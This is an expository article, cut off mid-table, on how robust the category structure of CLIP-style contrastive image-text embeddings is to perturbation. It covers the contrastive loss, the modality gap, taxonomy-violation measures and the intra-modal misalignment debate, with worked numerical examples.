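# How robust the category structure of contrastive image-text embeddings is to perturbation

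## What image-text embeddings are and what robust category structure means

An image-text embedding model turns each image or piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding. All the embeddings lie in one shared space and have the same number of entries, so a computer can compare a photograph with a sentence just as it compares two photographs. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use such models to search photo collections by typing a description, and many image generators rely on them.

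In the shared space, embeddings of things in the same category tend to lie nearer to each other than to embeddings of things in other categories. This pattern is called category structure. For example, the embedding of "bear" usually lies nearer to that of "pig" than to that of "banana", although nobody gave the model a list of animals and fruits. Whether category structure is robust depends on how someone changes the model and what has to stay the same afterwards.

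Researchers were using language to recognise images before CLIP, as OpenAI's overview of the model, *CLIP*, describes. In 2013 Richard Socher and co-authors at Stanford trained a model to make predictions in a space of word vectors, and it could predict two classes absent from its training. In 2016 Ang Li and co-authors reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by predicting words and phrases learned from the text around 30 million Flickr photos. CLIP's training objective had already appeared in ConVIRT, a model for medical images. Developers still build on the same approach. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) presents a two-encoder model with 1.2 billion parameters that also handles video and many languages.

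### Two encoders and one measure of similarity

A CLIP-type model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which share no weights. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches of fixed size, converts each patch into a vector, and processes them together with one extra learned vector. A linear projection of that extra vector's final state gives the image embedding. The text encoder splits a caption into words or word fragments, converts each into a vector, and produces one embedding for the whole caption.

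The model then scales every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. Only direction is left to carry information, and the natural measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos), so the item with the highest cosine is also the nearest.

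### The contrastive loss, worked through on two pairs

Untrained encoders give a photograph and its caption embeddings that point in unrelated directions. Contrastive training raises the similarity of matching image-text pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs has N matches and N² − N mismatches, so each CLIP batch has more than a billion mismatches.

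The loss is the number that training reduces by adjusting the weights of both encoders. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write it as the average of two halves. With x for image embeddings and y for text embeddings, both of length 1, the halves are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{T\to I}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

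The first half treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the captions in the batch as the options. The second half does the same for each caption, with the images as options. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity before the comparison.

Suppose a batch holds one photo of a bear and one of a pig, each with its caption, and the encoders currently give these invented cosines:

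| | "a photo of a bear" | "a photo of a pig" |
|---|---|---|
| Bear photo | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Pig photo | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the four entries become 30, 25, 22 and 28. For the bear photo, the right caption receives a probability of e³⁰/(e³⁰ + e²⁵), or 0.9933, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.0067. The pig photo contributes 0.0025, so the image-to-text half averages 0.0046. The text-to-image half uses the columns. The bear caption contributes 0.0003 and the pig caption 0.0486, for an average of 0.0245. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two halves, 0.0145. Most of it comes from the pig caption, whose cosine with the bear photo (0.25) is almost as high as its cosine with the pig photo (0.28). The next training step will mainly push those two cosines apart.

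Small differences like these affect the loss more when the temperature is low. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) notes that CLIP learns its temperature, which starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01. A lead of a few hundredths gives near certainty at 0.01, but at 0.07 the same four cosines would give a loss of 0.383, not far below the 0.693 of a random guess between two options.

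Two properties of this loss matter for category structure. First, it depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to all four cosines in the table would not change it. Training therefore sets no absolute level at which a pair counts as similar. Second, the loss contains no categories. Captions about a pig and a banana both count simply as mismatches for the bear photo, and no term rewards placing "bear" nearer to "pig" than to "banana".

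### Zero-shot classification and the modality gap

A trained model can label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds it. The image receives the label whose description embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This works very well on easy material. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) reports 99.6% accuracy for one CLIP model on a set of cat and dog photos. Results are weaker on harder or less familiar material. OpenAI reported 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, and results barely better than chance at counting objects.

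A zero-shot label depends on which descriptions the model can choose from. When OpenAI gave CLIP a list of labels that included a few offensive ones, such as "criminal" and "animal", the model assigned about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under to the offensive group. Adding the label "child" cut the share to about 8.7%, even though the images and their embeddings were the same.

Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, even though training pulls matching images and texts together. This separation is called the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of input, here image or text. The gap vector is the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. Liang and colleagues measured its length in CLIP as 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1.

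### Text with text, image with image, image with text

In an image-text embedding space, "bear is near pig" can describe a within-modality or a cross-modal similarity. A within-modality similarity compares text with text, such as "a photo of a bear" with "a photo of a pig", or images with images. The image comparison can use one photo of each animal, but more often it uses the average embedding of many photos of each. A cross-modal similarity compares an image with text, such as a photo of a bear with the words "a photo of a pig". *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists averaging image embeddings and encoding a name as the two common ways to obtain a vector for a concept.

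The contrastive loss acts directly only on cross-modal similarities, those between an image embedding and a text embedding. Zero-shot classification uses the same kind of similarity, but training affects within-modality similarities, such as that between the words "bear" and "pig", only indirectly, through images. Mistretta and colleagues conclude that within-modality similarities are unreliable. Herzog and Wang reply that enough cross-modal similarities determine the within-modality ones, so these are not arbitrary even though the loss has no term for them.

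Cosines within a modality also can't be compared directly with cosines between modalities. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 images and captions and computed the cosine for every pair of images and every pair of captions. The average was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, so a cosine of 0.5 between two captions is typical of a random pair and doesn't show that they are related. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, plotted the distributions for CLIP and found that similarities within each modality are higher than those between image and text. A study can therefore find a cosine of 0.8 between the words "bear" and "pig" and only 0.25 between a bear photo and the words "a photo of a pig" without the two results conflicting.

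### What can survive a perturbation

A perturbation is any deliberate change to the model, its inputs or its vectors. The strictest standard of robustness requires similarity values to stay the same, so that a cosine of 0.80 between bear and pig is still 0.80 afterwards. This matters to anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, for instance to discard every image-caption pair with a similarity below 0.3.

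A weaker standard requires only that triplet order, meaning which of two items is nearer to a third, stays the same. For "bear", the order holds if "pig" is still nearer than "banana", even if both similarities have changed. The margin is the difference between the two similarities. Much of the literature uses this standard without naming it. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, count a model as robust when disturbing its embeddings doesn't change its output, which in zero-shot classification is the description that ranks first. Nguyen and colleagues define hierarchical angular separation as the property that a concept is more similar to its own subtypes than to concepts on other branches of a taxonomy. This property consists of many triplet orders, such as "animal" being nearer to "bear" than to "banana".

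Robustness can also mean that the difference between the mean similarity of all pairs within a category and the mean similarity of pairs from different categories persists under perturbation. Herzog and Wang examine histograms that show this kind of evidence, with same-class and different-class image pairs in different colours.

Made-up cosines for the three words show how much these standards can differ. "Bear" and "pig" are the only pair within a category, and the other two pairs cross categories.

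| | bear–pig | bear–banana | pig–banana | Margin for "bear" | Within-category minus across-category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.10 | 0.11 |
| Change A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.07 | 0.095 |
| Change B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Change A alters every value, two of them by 0.18, but "bear" is still closer to "pig" than to "banana". Checking only the values would therefore show serious damage, even though the order is intact. Change B leaves the bear-pig cosine alone and moves the other two by equal amounts in opposite directions. The within-category average is still 0.80 and the across-category average still 0.69, but "bear" is now closer to "banana" than to "pig". With thousands of pairs instead of three, averages can hide many such flips.

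The margin determines how much the similarities must change before their order can flip. If no similarity changes by more than ε, an order with a margin above 2ε cannot flip, because at worst one similarity falls by ε while the other rises by ε. With a margin of 0.10, the order therefore holds as long as each similarity changes by less than 0.05.

The direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. If b, p and n are the vectors of "bear", "pig" and "banana", the margin is b · (p − n), and moving b by a displacement d changes the margin by d · (p − n). Scaling the moved vector back to length 1 multiplies both similarities by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. In the "before" row, the margin is 0.10 and the distance between p and n is √(2(1 − 0.68)), or 0.8, so no displacement of "bear" shorter than 0.10/0.8 = 0.125 can flip the triplet. A much longer displacement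 at right angles to p − n leaves the order intact. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports only the size of the shift for reworded questions and altered images, which cannot by itself show whether a category order survived.

### What the studies change

Some experiments move the vectors after the encoders have produced them. Liang and colleagues shift all image and text embeddings along the gap vector, and Chowers and colleagues add random noise. Other experiments change the modality contribution, which is how much the text and the image each determine a combined representation. The bear, pig and banana triplet comes from an experiment of this kind that rescales a model's attention. Others change the inputs by rewording a caption or degrading a picture. For example, Chowers and colleagues show an image whose CLIP label flips between dog and frog when "a photo of a" becomes "photograph of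 the". The experiments that take the most compute change the training. Mager and colleagues add image-image and text-text mismatches to the loss, so that training also acts directly on within-modality similarities.

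## Category structure in trained models and where it comes from

How much a perturbation damages category structure depends on how much structure was already there. Earlier studies found that CLIP embeddings roughly follow a taxonomy of nouns, but Nguyen and colleagues note that those studies did not measure how closely the embeddings follow it across models and scales. Their measure is a count of mistakes, and it works for both image and text embeddings.

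### Counting departures from a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a tree of concepts. Suppose "animal" and "fruit" hang from a common root, with "bear" and "pig" under "animal" and "banana" and "apple" under "fruit". The descendants of a concept are all the concepts beneath it. Its off-branch concepts are all the others, apart from the concept itself and those above it. With h for an embedding, hierarchical angular separation holds when

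$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w)$$

for every concept u that has descendants, every descendant v of u and every off-branch concept w. "Animal" must therefore be nearer to "bear" and to "pig" than to "fruit", "banana" or "apple".

Real embeddings seldom pass all of these tests, so Nguyen and colleagues count the failures. The least similar descendant of u sets a threshold:

$$s_u=\min_{v}\cos(h_u,h_v)$$

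The violation percentage at u is the share of its off-branch concepts whose cosine with u is at least as high as this threshold. The root has no off-branch concepts and the lowest concepts have no descendants, so the count leaves both out. These invented cosines show how it works:

| Concept u | animal | bear | pig | fruit | banana | apple | Threshold | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
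| animal | – | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 of 3 |
| fruit | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0 of 3 |

The threshold for "animal" is its cosine with "pig", and its cosine with "fruit" is higher. The violation percentage is 33.3% for "animal" and 0% for "fruit", with a mean of 16.7%.

The count uses only concepts with descendants as u, so it doesn't check the running example, whether "bear" is nearer to "pig" than to "banana". For example, if the six embeddings lie on a circle, with "animal" at 0°, "bear" at 40°, "pig" at −40°, "banana" at 50°, "fruit" at 55° and "apple" at 60°, there are no violations, yet "bear" is 10° from "banana" and 80° from "pig". This can only happen when a category is wide compared with its distance from other categories. If "bear" and "pig" are both within an angle α of "animal", they are at most 2α apart. If "banana" is also more than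 3α from "animal", it is more than 2α from "bear", so "bear" must be nearer to "pig" than to "banana".

Under the strict definition, a single odd descendant can distort the result for a whole category. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a 95th percentile instead of the minimum in their measurements. An appendix clarifies that this is a percentile of the angles. A large angle means a low cosine, so the relaxed threshold ignores roughly the 5% of descendants least similar to the concept. The main text describes it as the 95th percentile of the cosines, which would keep only the few most similar descendants. Because the threshold is relaxed, the published percentages are somewhat lower than the strict definition would give. The change hardly affects concepts with few descendants. In the table above, the threshold for "animal" would rise from 0.780 to 0.784, and "fruit" would still exceed it.

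### Images follow the taxonomy before any training

Nguyen and colleagues applied the measure to the 1.28 million training photos of ImageNet, arranged in a tree of 1,375 concepts according to WordNet, a database that orders English nouns from general to specific. They computed the measure with 375 of these concepts in turn as u, each with about 1,350 off-branch concepts. The image embedding of a photographed class is the average of its photos' embeddings. For a broader concept such as "animal", the average is over the photos of every class beneath it.

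They compared four ways of turning a photo into a vector. The first lists the photo's 150,528 pixel values. The second uses a ViT-L/14 image encoder with random weights, and the third uses OpenAI's trained CLIP encoder of the same size. The fourth ignores the photo and draws a random vector. Each has a control that keeps the shape of the tree but moves the photographed classes to random places in it, so "animal" might become the average of bears, bridges and bananas.

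| Vectors | Violations, real taxonomy | Violations, shuffled taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The control matters because an average tends to be near the things that went into it, even when they have nothing else in common. This is why trained CLIP has only 32.9% violations on a meaningless tree, compared with 76% for random vectors. The fair comparison is therefore between the two columns: on the real taxonomy, raw pixels and the untrained encoder have about half as many violations as their controls, and trained CLIP has about an eleventh as many. This means some of the taxonomy is present in the pixels, an encoder with random weights preserves it, and training makes it much stronger.

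If the average for "animal" includes the same bear photos as the average for "bear", the accidental features of those photos draw the two averages together. This would have hidden the difference between trained CLIP and random vectors. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect and found that when averages shared photos, random vectors had only 1.19% violations, fewer than trained CLIP's 2.76%. For the table above, they split each class's photos into halves and compared a concept's average from one half only with averages from the other. In this test, the split raised the figure for random vectors to 76% and left trained CLIP's unchanged.

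The result holds with other untrained encoders and with a second taxonomy. Five other untrained encoders, including one of a different design, had between 27.6% and 29.6% violations. When every subtype counted equally towards its parent, however many photos it had, trained CLIP had 3.9% violations and its control had 34.5%. On a separate collection of bird photos with its own taxonomy, the corresponding figures were 3.8% and 41.2%.

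### Text follows it only afterwards

The words "bear" and "pig" are just different strings of symbols to an untrained text encoder, whereas photos of the two animals may share colours, textures and surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues found many violations at every depth of the tree for the untrained text encoder, but few at any depth for OpenAI's CLIP and for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. The result was the same whether they encoded a concept's name directly or averaged the text embeddings that belong to the concept.

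The image and text encoders also differ in this way in SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, two more recent image-text models. In both, the image encoder follows the taxonomy to some extent even before training. The text encoder does so only after training, so its embeddings must acquire this structure during training.

### Broad categories account for the largest differences

A count of violations reveals little about how a model separates broad categories from fine ones. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) examined this by applying principal component analysis to CLIP text embeddings for 75 classes from five categories: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. The method finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all those already found. Along each direction, the paper divided the average distance between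 classes from different categories by the average distance between classes from the same category.

The ratio was 5.02 for the first component and averaged 1.62 for the next four. The largest differences in the text space are therefore between categories, such as cats and buildings, while later components do more to distinguish classes within a category, such as cat breeds. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the ten pairs of classes the first component separated most each spanned two categories, and that their separation was 76% smaller on components two to five.

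That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because pairs chosen for being far apart in one direction will usually be closer in others. The analysis also doesn't compare its results with those from an untrained encoder or shuffled categories, and any set of vectors in five distinct groups would show those groups in its early components.

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that both levels matter. CLIP recognised none of the photos of anarsa, a traditional Indian sweet, although its text embedding for the word lay among those of other Indian sweets. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the vector for the word until it matched a few photos. Its nearest neighbours became kachori and aloo tikki, snacks that look similar but aren't sweets. Its highest cosine similarity with any other text embedding fell from about 0.93 to 0.29. When they did the same for malapua, a sweet that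 looks much like anarsa, accuracy on anarsa dropped from 100% to 30%.

They then added two terms to the training objective. One keeps a new word close to its broad category along the early components, and the other pushes it away from look-alikes along the later ones. On 80 Indian dishes, matching to photos alone gave 45.3% accuracy. Adding the early-component term raised it to 52.6%, and adding both terms raised it to 69.1%. The average cosine between photos and their correct names fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but the names were better placed relative to other words, which zero-shot classification depends on.

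### Where "dog" is nearer to "pig" than to "guide dog"

Close up, the text embeddings follow a taxonomy much less well. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, were developing a way to make an image generator forget a concept, and needed to know which other terms should disappear with it. They used a language model to list 15 terms that mean "dog" or a kind of dog and 15 for similar but distinct animals, and measured how far the CLIP embedding of each lay from that of "dog". Some of the results were:

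| Term | Cosine with "dog" | Distance from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.912 | 0.419 |
| domestic dog | 0.893 | 0.463 |
| pig | 0.891 | 0.466 |
| service dog | 0.858 | 0.533 |
| guide dog | 0.855 | 0.539 |
| domestic cat | 0.821 | 0.598 |

"Dog" is nearer to "cat" and "pig" than to "guide dog", so hierarchical angular separation fails here. If all 15 dog terms count as the dog branch, "hound" sets the threshold at 0.838. Six of the 15 other animals exceed it (cat, pig, wolf, fox, dingo and goat), so the violation percentage is 40%. The relaxed threshold would reduce the number of violations only to five, or 33%.

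This is compatible with the low averages from WordNet. The 15 other animals were meant to be hard to tell from dogs, whereas most of the 1,350 or so off-branch concepts in the WordNet tree have little to do with the concept being tested. Even a violation percentage of 3% puts about 40 concepts on the wrong side of the threshold, and for dogs those are likely to be close relatives like cats and pigs. The measure mostly reflects how well a model separates dogs from unrelated concepts such as bridges and bananas, and the relaxed threshold can exclude a few outlying terms such as "guide dog".

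Wording also seems to strongly affect the similarities in the table. "Cat" and "domestic cat" name the same animal, but their cosines with "dog" differ by 0.09, more than the 0.06 difference between those of "cat" and "guide dog". "Domestic dog" is a synonym of "dog" but lies further from it than "cat" does. Short everyday nouns may simply lie near one another, though Xue and colleagues did not separate the effect of phrasing from that of meaning.

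For their purpose, distance was a poor guide to what belongs to a concept. A region around "dog" in the text space, for example, contains other animals and misses some dogs. They erased 20 object concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, choosing the related terms in two ways. When they drew neighbours at random from a sphere around the concept in CLIP space, the generator still produced recognisable images for 62.4% of related terms that the erasure training had not used. When they used the language model's lists, the figure was 26.3%.

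### What the ideal score measures

The loss contains no categories, so they have to come from the data. Bayes' rule shows what it asks of an ideal model. Take an image x and N captions, one of which belongs to it while the others come from random pairs. Let p(y|x) be the probability of caption y for this image, and p(y) its frequency in the whole collection. The probability that the i-th caption is the right one is

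$$\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j}p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

The model's probability has the same form, with exp(s(x,y)) in place of each ratio. The score s(x,y) is the cosine similarity divided by the temperature. The image-to-text half of the loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree. This requires exp(s(x,y)) to equal p(y|x)/p(y) times a factor that may vary with the image but not with the caption.

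The text-to-image half leads to p(x|y)/p(x), times a factor that may vary with the caption but not with the image. The two ratios are the same number, since both equal p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). The factors must then be equal too, and a factor that can depend on neither the image nor the caption is a constant. So the ideal score is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction is how many times as often an image and a text occur together as they would by chance, and its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) builds on this result for the two-sided loss. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) extends the interpretation to SigLIP, which judges each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Small differences in cosine can therefore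 correspond to large differences in the data. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, for example, a cosine higher by 0.05 would correspond to a ratio e⁵, or about 148, times as high.

Words with similar photographs end up close together because they need similar scores. Suppose a collection has 300 photos, 100 for each word, in three kinds of setting:

| | Woodland photos | Farm photos | Kitchen photos |
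|---|---|---|---|
| "bear" | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| "pig" | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| "banana" | 5 | 5 | 90 |

By chance, each cell would hold 33.3 photos. Dividing each count by that number and taking the logarithm gives the ideal scores, apart from the constant:

| | Woodland photos | Farm photos | Kitchen photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bear" | 0.81 | −0.51 | −1.90 |
| "pig" | −0.51 | 0.81 | −1.90 |
| "banana" | −1.90 | −1.90 | 0.99 |

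If each row is treated as a vector, "bear" is at a distance of 1.87 from "pig" and 4.20 from "banana". "Bear" and "pig" can be close because the two words occur with similar kinds of photo, even if no photo shows both animals.

For an image x, the scores of "bear" and "pig" differ by x · (b − p)/τ, where b and p are the two text embeddings and τ is the temperature. If this difference is small for images that point in many different directions, b − p must be short, so the two embeddings are close together. But b − p remains unconstrained along directions in which images hardly vary, which is part of the dispute over whether the loss fixes similarities within one modality.

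No real model reaches the ideal. A pair that never occurs would need a score of minus infinity, but a cosine divided by 0.01 can't go below −100. Embeddings of a few hundred numbers each also can't reproduce every ratio among millions of images and texts, so training has to favour the broad regularities.

Word embeddings offer a close parallel. Word2vec, an older method that learns vectors from which words appear near one another, approximately finds the main components of the table of pointwise mutual information between words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that if co-occurrence depends on how close two words are in a hierarchy, those components run from coarse to fine. Agarwal and colleagues found the same order in CLIP's text embeddings, although CLIP learns from image-text pairs rather than neighbouring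 words.

### How text takes over the arrangement of images

Similar photographs can explain why "bear" lies near "pig", but not why "animal" lies nearer to both than to "banana", as hierarchical angular separation requires. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the position of "animal" to captions at several levels of generality. One person captions a photo "brown bear", another "bear" and a third "animal".

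In their mathematical model, each photographed class has a typical image vector, its prototype, and each photo's embedding is that prototype plus random variation. The prototype of a broader concept is the average of the prototypes of the classes beneath it. Each photo has one caption, which names its class or a concept above it, and the photos captioned with a broad concept come equally from all the classes it covers. Training keeps the image embeddings fixed and adjusts one free text vector for each concept.

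An exact solution exists for a simplified loss that replaces the exponentials and logarithms with plain sums. It rewards a high inner product between a caption and its own image and penalises the average inner product with the others. An added penalty, λ/2 times the squared length of every text vector, stops the vectors from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best text vector for concept k:

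$$a_k=c_k\left(\bar z_k-\xi_k\,\bar z\right)$$

Here z̄ₖ is the mean of the images whose caption names k, z̄ is the mean of all images, and cₖ is a positive number that affects only the length. The matching pairs pull the text vector towards the mean of its own images, and the mismatched pairs push it away from images in general. In a large collection of N images and M concepts, where Nₖ captions name k, the amount subtracted is close to

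$$\xi_k\approx\frac12+\frac{N}{2MN_k}$$

This equals 1 for a concept with the average number of captions and is higher for rarer ones.

For example, suppose the prototypes are (1, 0.5, 0.3) for "bear", (1, 0.5, −0.3) for "pig", (1, −0.5, 0.3) for "banana" and (1, −0.5, −0.3) for "apple", where the first entry represents what all photos share. Half the photos captioned "animal" show bears and half show pigs, so their mean is (1, 0.5, 0). The mean of all photos is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting this overall mean from the prototypes and the "animal" mean gives text vectors of (0, 0.5, 0.3) for "bear", (0, 0.5, −0.3) for "pig", (0, −0.5, 0.3) for "banana" and (0, 0.5, 0) for "animal".

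| | Image side | Text side |
|---|---|---|
| animal–bear | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| animal–banana | 0.58 | −0.86 |
| bear–pig | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| bear–banana | 0.63 | −0.47 |

All four values change, but "animal" is still nearer to "bear" than to "banana", and "bear" is still nearer to "pig". The text embeddings have the same order of similarity as the image embeddings, but different cosines. The subtraction also keeps the text embeddings away from the centre of the image embeddings, which Nguyen and colleagues offer as one explanation of the modality gap.

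### The limit on text-side violations

The subtraction doesn't always preserve order, but the amount it can change cosines and margins is bounded. Let D be an upper limit on how far the subtraction and the random variation between photos together move any prototype, and let ρ be the length of the shortest prototype. Moving a vector of length ρ or more by at most D moves its unit-length version by at most 2D/ρ. A cosine involves two vectors, so it changes by at most 4D/ρ, and a margin changes by at most twice that.

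Any order that holds on the image side by a margin above 8D/ρ therefore also holds on the text side. A concept's violation percentage in text is at most the percentage of off-branch concepts that, on the image side, violate the threshold or come within 8D/ρ of violating it. The theorem requires D to be less than ρ/4. Because D depends on chance variation between photos, the theorem holds with a probability chosen in advance.

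CLIP's actual loss has no exact solution of this kind, but Nguyen and colleagues show that the text vectors that minimize it take nearly the same form when λ is large enough. A similar limit applies, with 16 in place of 8. CLIP itself doesn't use the λ penalty, because it scales every embedding to length 1, and it trains both encoders at once instead of keeping the image vectors fixed. Real captions are also less evenly distributed than the model's. Most captions that say "dog" might belong to photos of dalmatians, for example. Nguyen and colleagues derive the term that this unevenness adds to the displacement.

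The penalty may matter less than the proof implies. On an artificial tree with a CLIP-style loss, the rate of text-side violations was 1.76% at λ = 0.00001, 0.06% at 0.0001 and zero at 0.001, even though the prototypes did not meet the theorem's displacement condition.

For real photographs, the guarantee turns out to be empty. Nguyen and colleagues inserted CLIP's image prototypes for ImageNet into the formula, and the margin an order would need came out above 2, the largest difference two cosines can have. They then computed the best text vectors for the simplified loss anyway:

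| Fixed image encoder | Image-side violations | Text-side violations | Text-side, captions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 25.6% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 2.95% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 2.4% | 8.4% | 54.2% |

Most of the order carries over, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof allows for the worst case, in which each vector moves in the most harmful direction. The text vectors actually all move along the line of the overall image mean, so their shifts largely cancel when two cosines are compared. But with OpenAI's CLIP, text-side violations are more than three times as common as image-side ones, so many of them have no counterpart on the image side.

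The column with shuffled captions is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. This condition keeps the same images and the same number of captions per concept but assigns the general captions to random photos, so "animal" may be paired with a banana. More than half of the off-branch concepts then violate the order. The inheritance therefore depends on which images are paired with a general word, not just on how often the word appears.

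Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison without holding the images fixed. They trained both encoders of a smaller CLIP from scratch on ImageNet for 32 passes through the photos. Text-side violations were lowest from the first pass on when captions named either the class or a more general concept that includes it. They fell less when captions named only the class, and stayed high when the general captions were shuffled.

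### Words that no caption contains

The model predicts that concepts missing from the captions all end up with the same text vector, because nothing pulls their vectors towards any image and the mismatches push them all in the same way. If no caption mentioned "sun bear" or "plantain", the two would have the same vector, and "animal" would be no nearer to one than to the other, even if the images contained the full taxonomy.

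This result applies less strongly to real text encoders, which don't have a separate free vector for each word. They build embeddings from word fragments and shared weights, so training on common words can also shape the embedding of a rare one. The example of anarsa is consistent with this, since its text embedding lay among those of other sweets even though CLIP didn't recognise a single photo of it. Similarly, captions that name only the class would leave every broader concept with the same vector in the mathematical model, but they still reduced violations somewhat in the CLIP trained from scratch.

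### What the theory takes for granted

The transfer argument assumes that image embeddings already follow the taxonomy, so it can't explain how they come to follow it much more closely during training, when image-side violations fall from about 28% to about 3%. By the calculation above, text embeddings that copied an untrained image encoder would have 27.1% violations. The image embeddings must therefore improve too for the text embeddings to end up with few violations, and the captions probably help them improve.

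Nguyen and colleagues take one step towards explaining this. In the simplified loss, they update the text and then move the images once. All photos with the same caption then receive the same vector, which averages away much of the random variation between them. This reduces noise, but it doesn't show that a wrong order would become right, or come close to describing how two encoders learn together over many steps.

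It is still unclear why raw pixels follow a taxonomy. Shared backgrounds are one possible explanation, since people mostly photograph bears and pigs outdoors and bananas on tables. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Repeating their count on photos with the backgrounds removed would show how much of the taxonomic structure in the pixels comes from the animals and fruit themselves.

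## Whether training on pairs fixes similarities within one modality

Mistretta and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss leaves similarities within one modality uncalibrated because it compares images only with texts. They call this problem intra-modal misalignment. If they are right, the similarity ranking of "bear", "pig" and "banana" could depend partly on chance, and a second training run on the same data could produce a different one.

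### Two arrangements with the same image-text scores

The similarity of two captions to the same photo only loosely constrains their similarity to each other. If each caption has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the photo, their cosine similarity with each other can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

More photos and captions don't obviously remove this freedom. Multiply every image embedding x by an invertible matrix A, and every text embedding y by the transpose of A's inverse. The two changes cancel:

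$$(Ax)\cdot(A^{-\top}y)=x^\top A^\top A^{-\top}y=x\cdot y$$

Every image-text product stays the same, but the product of two images x and x′ becomes xᵀAᵀAx′. This equals the old product for all vectors only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which makes A a rotation or a reflection.

In two dimensions, for example, these two arrangements have the same image-text cosines:

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
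|---|---|---|
| "bear" | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| "pig" | (0.96, −0.28) | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Bear photo | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Pig photo | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.96, −0.28) |
| Cosine of each photo with its own word | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Cosine of each photo with the other word | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Cosine of "bear" with "pig" | 0.843 | 0.280 |

The second arrangement comes from multiplying the first entry of each word in the first arrangement by 5/6 and the second entry by 15/7, and dividing the entries of each photo by the same numbers. All eight vectors have length 1. Both arrangements have the same contrastive loss, although the two words are close together in one and far apart in the other.

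### Turning a photo into a text

Mistretta and colleagues tested whether comparisons within one modality work less well in practice. To find similar photos, a search system normally compares a query photo's image embedding with those of the photos in a collection. They made this comparison cross-modal by replacing the query's embedding with a text embedding of similar content, which they call modality inversion.

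The method adds an invented word to the phrase "a photo of" and adjusts that word's vector over 150 steps to bring the text encoder's output close to the photo's embedding. Both encoders stay frozen. To turn a caption into an image embedding, the method adjusts one to four invented image patches over 1,000 steps.

They scored the searches by mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant item ranks ahead of every irrelevant one. For classification, the table gives accuracy in percent.

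| Task | CLIP model | Usual comparison | Inverted query |
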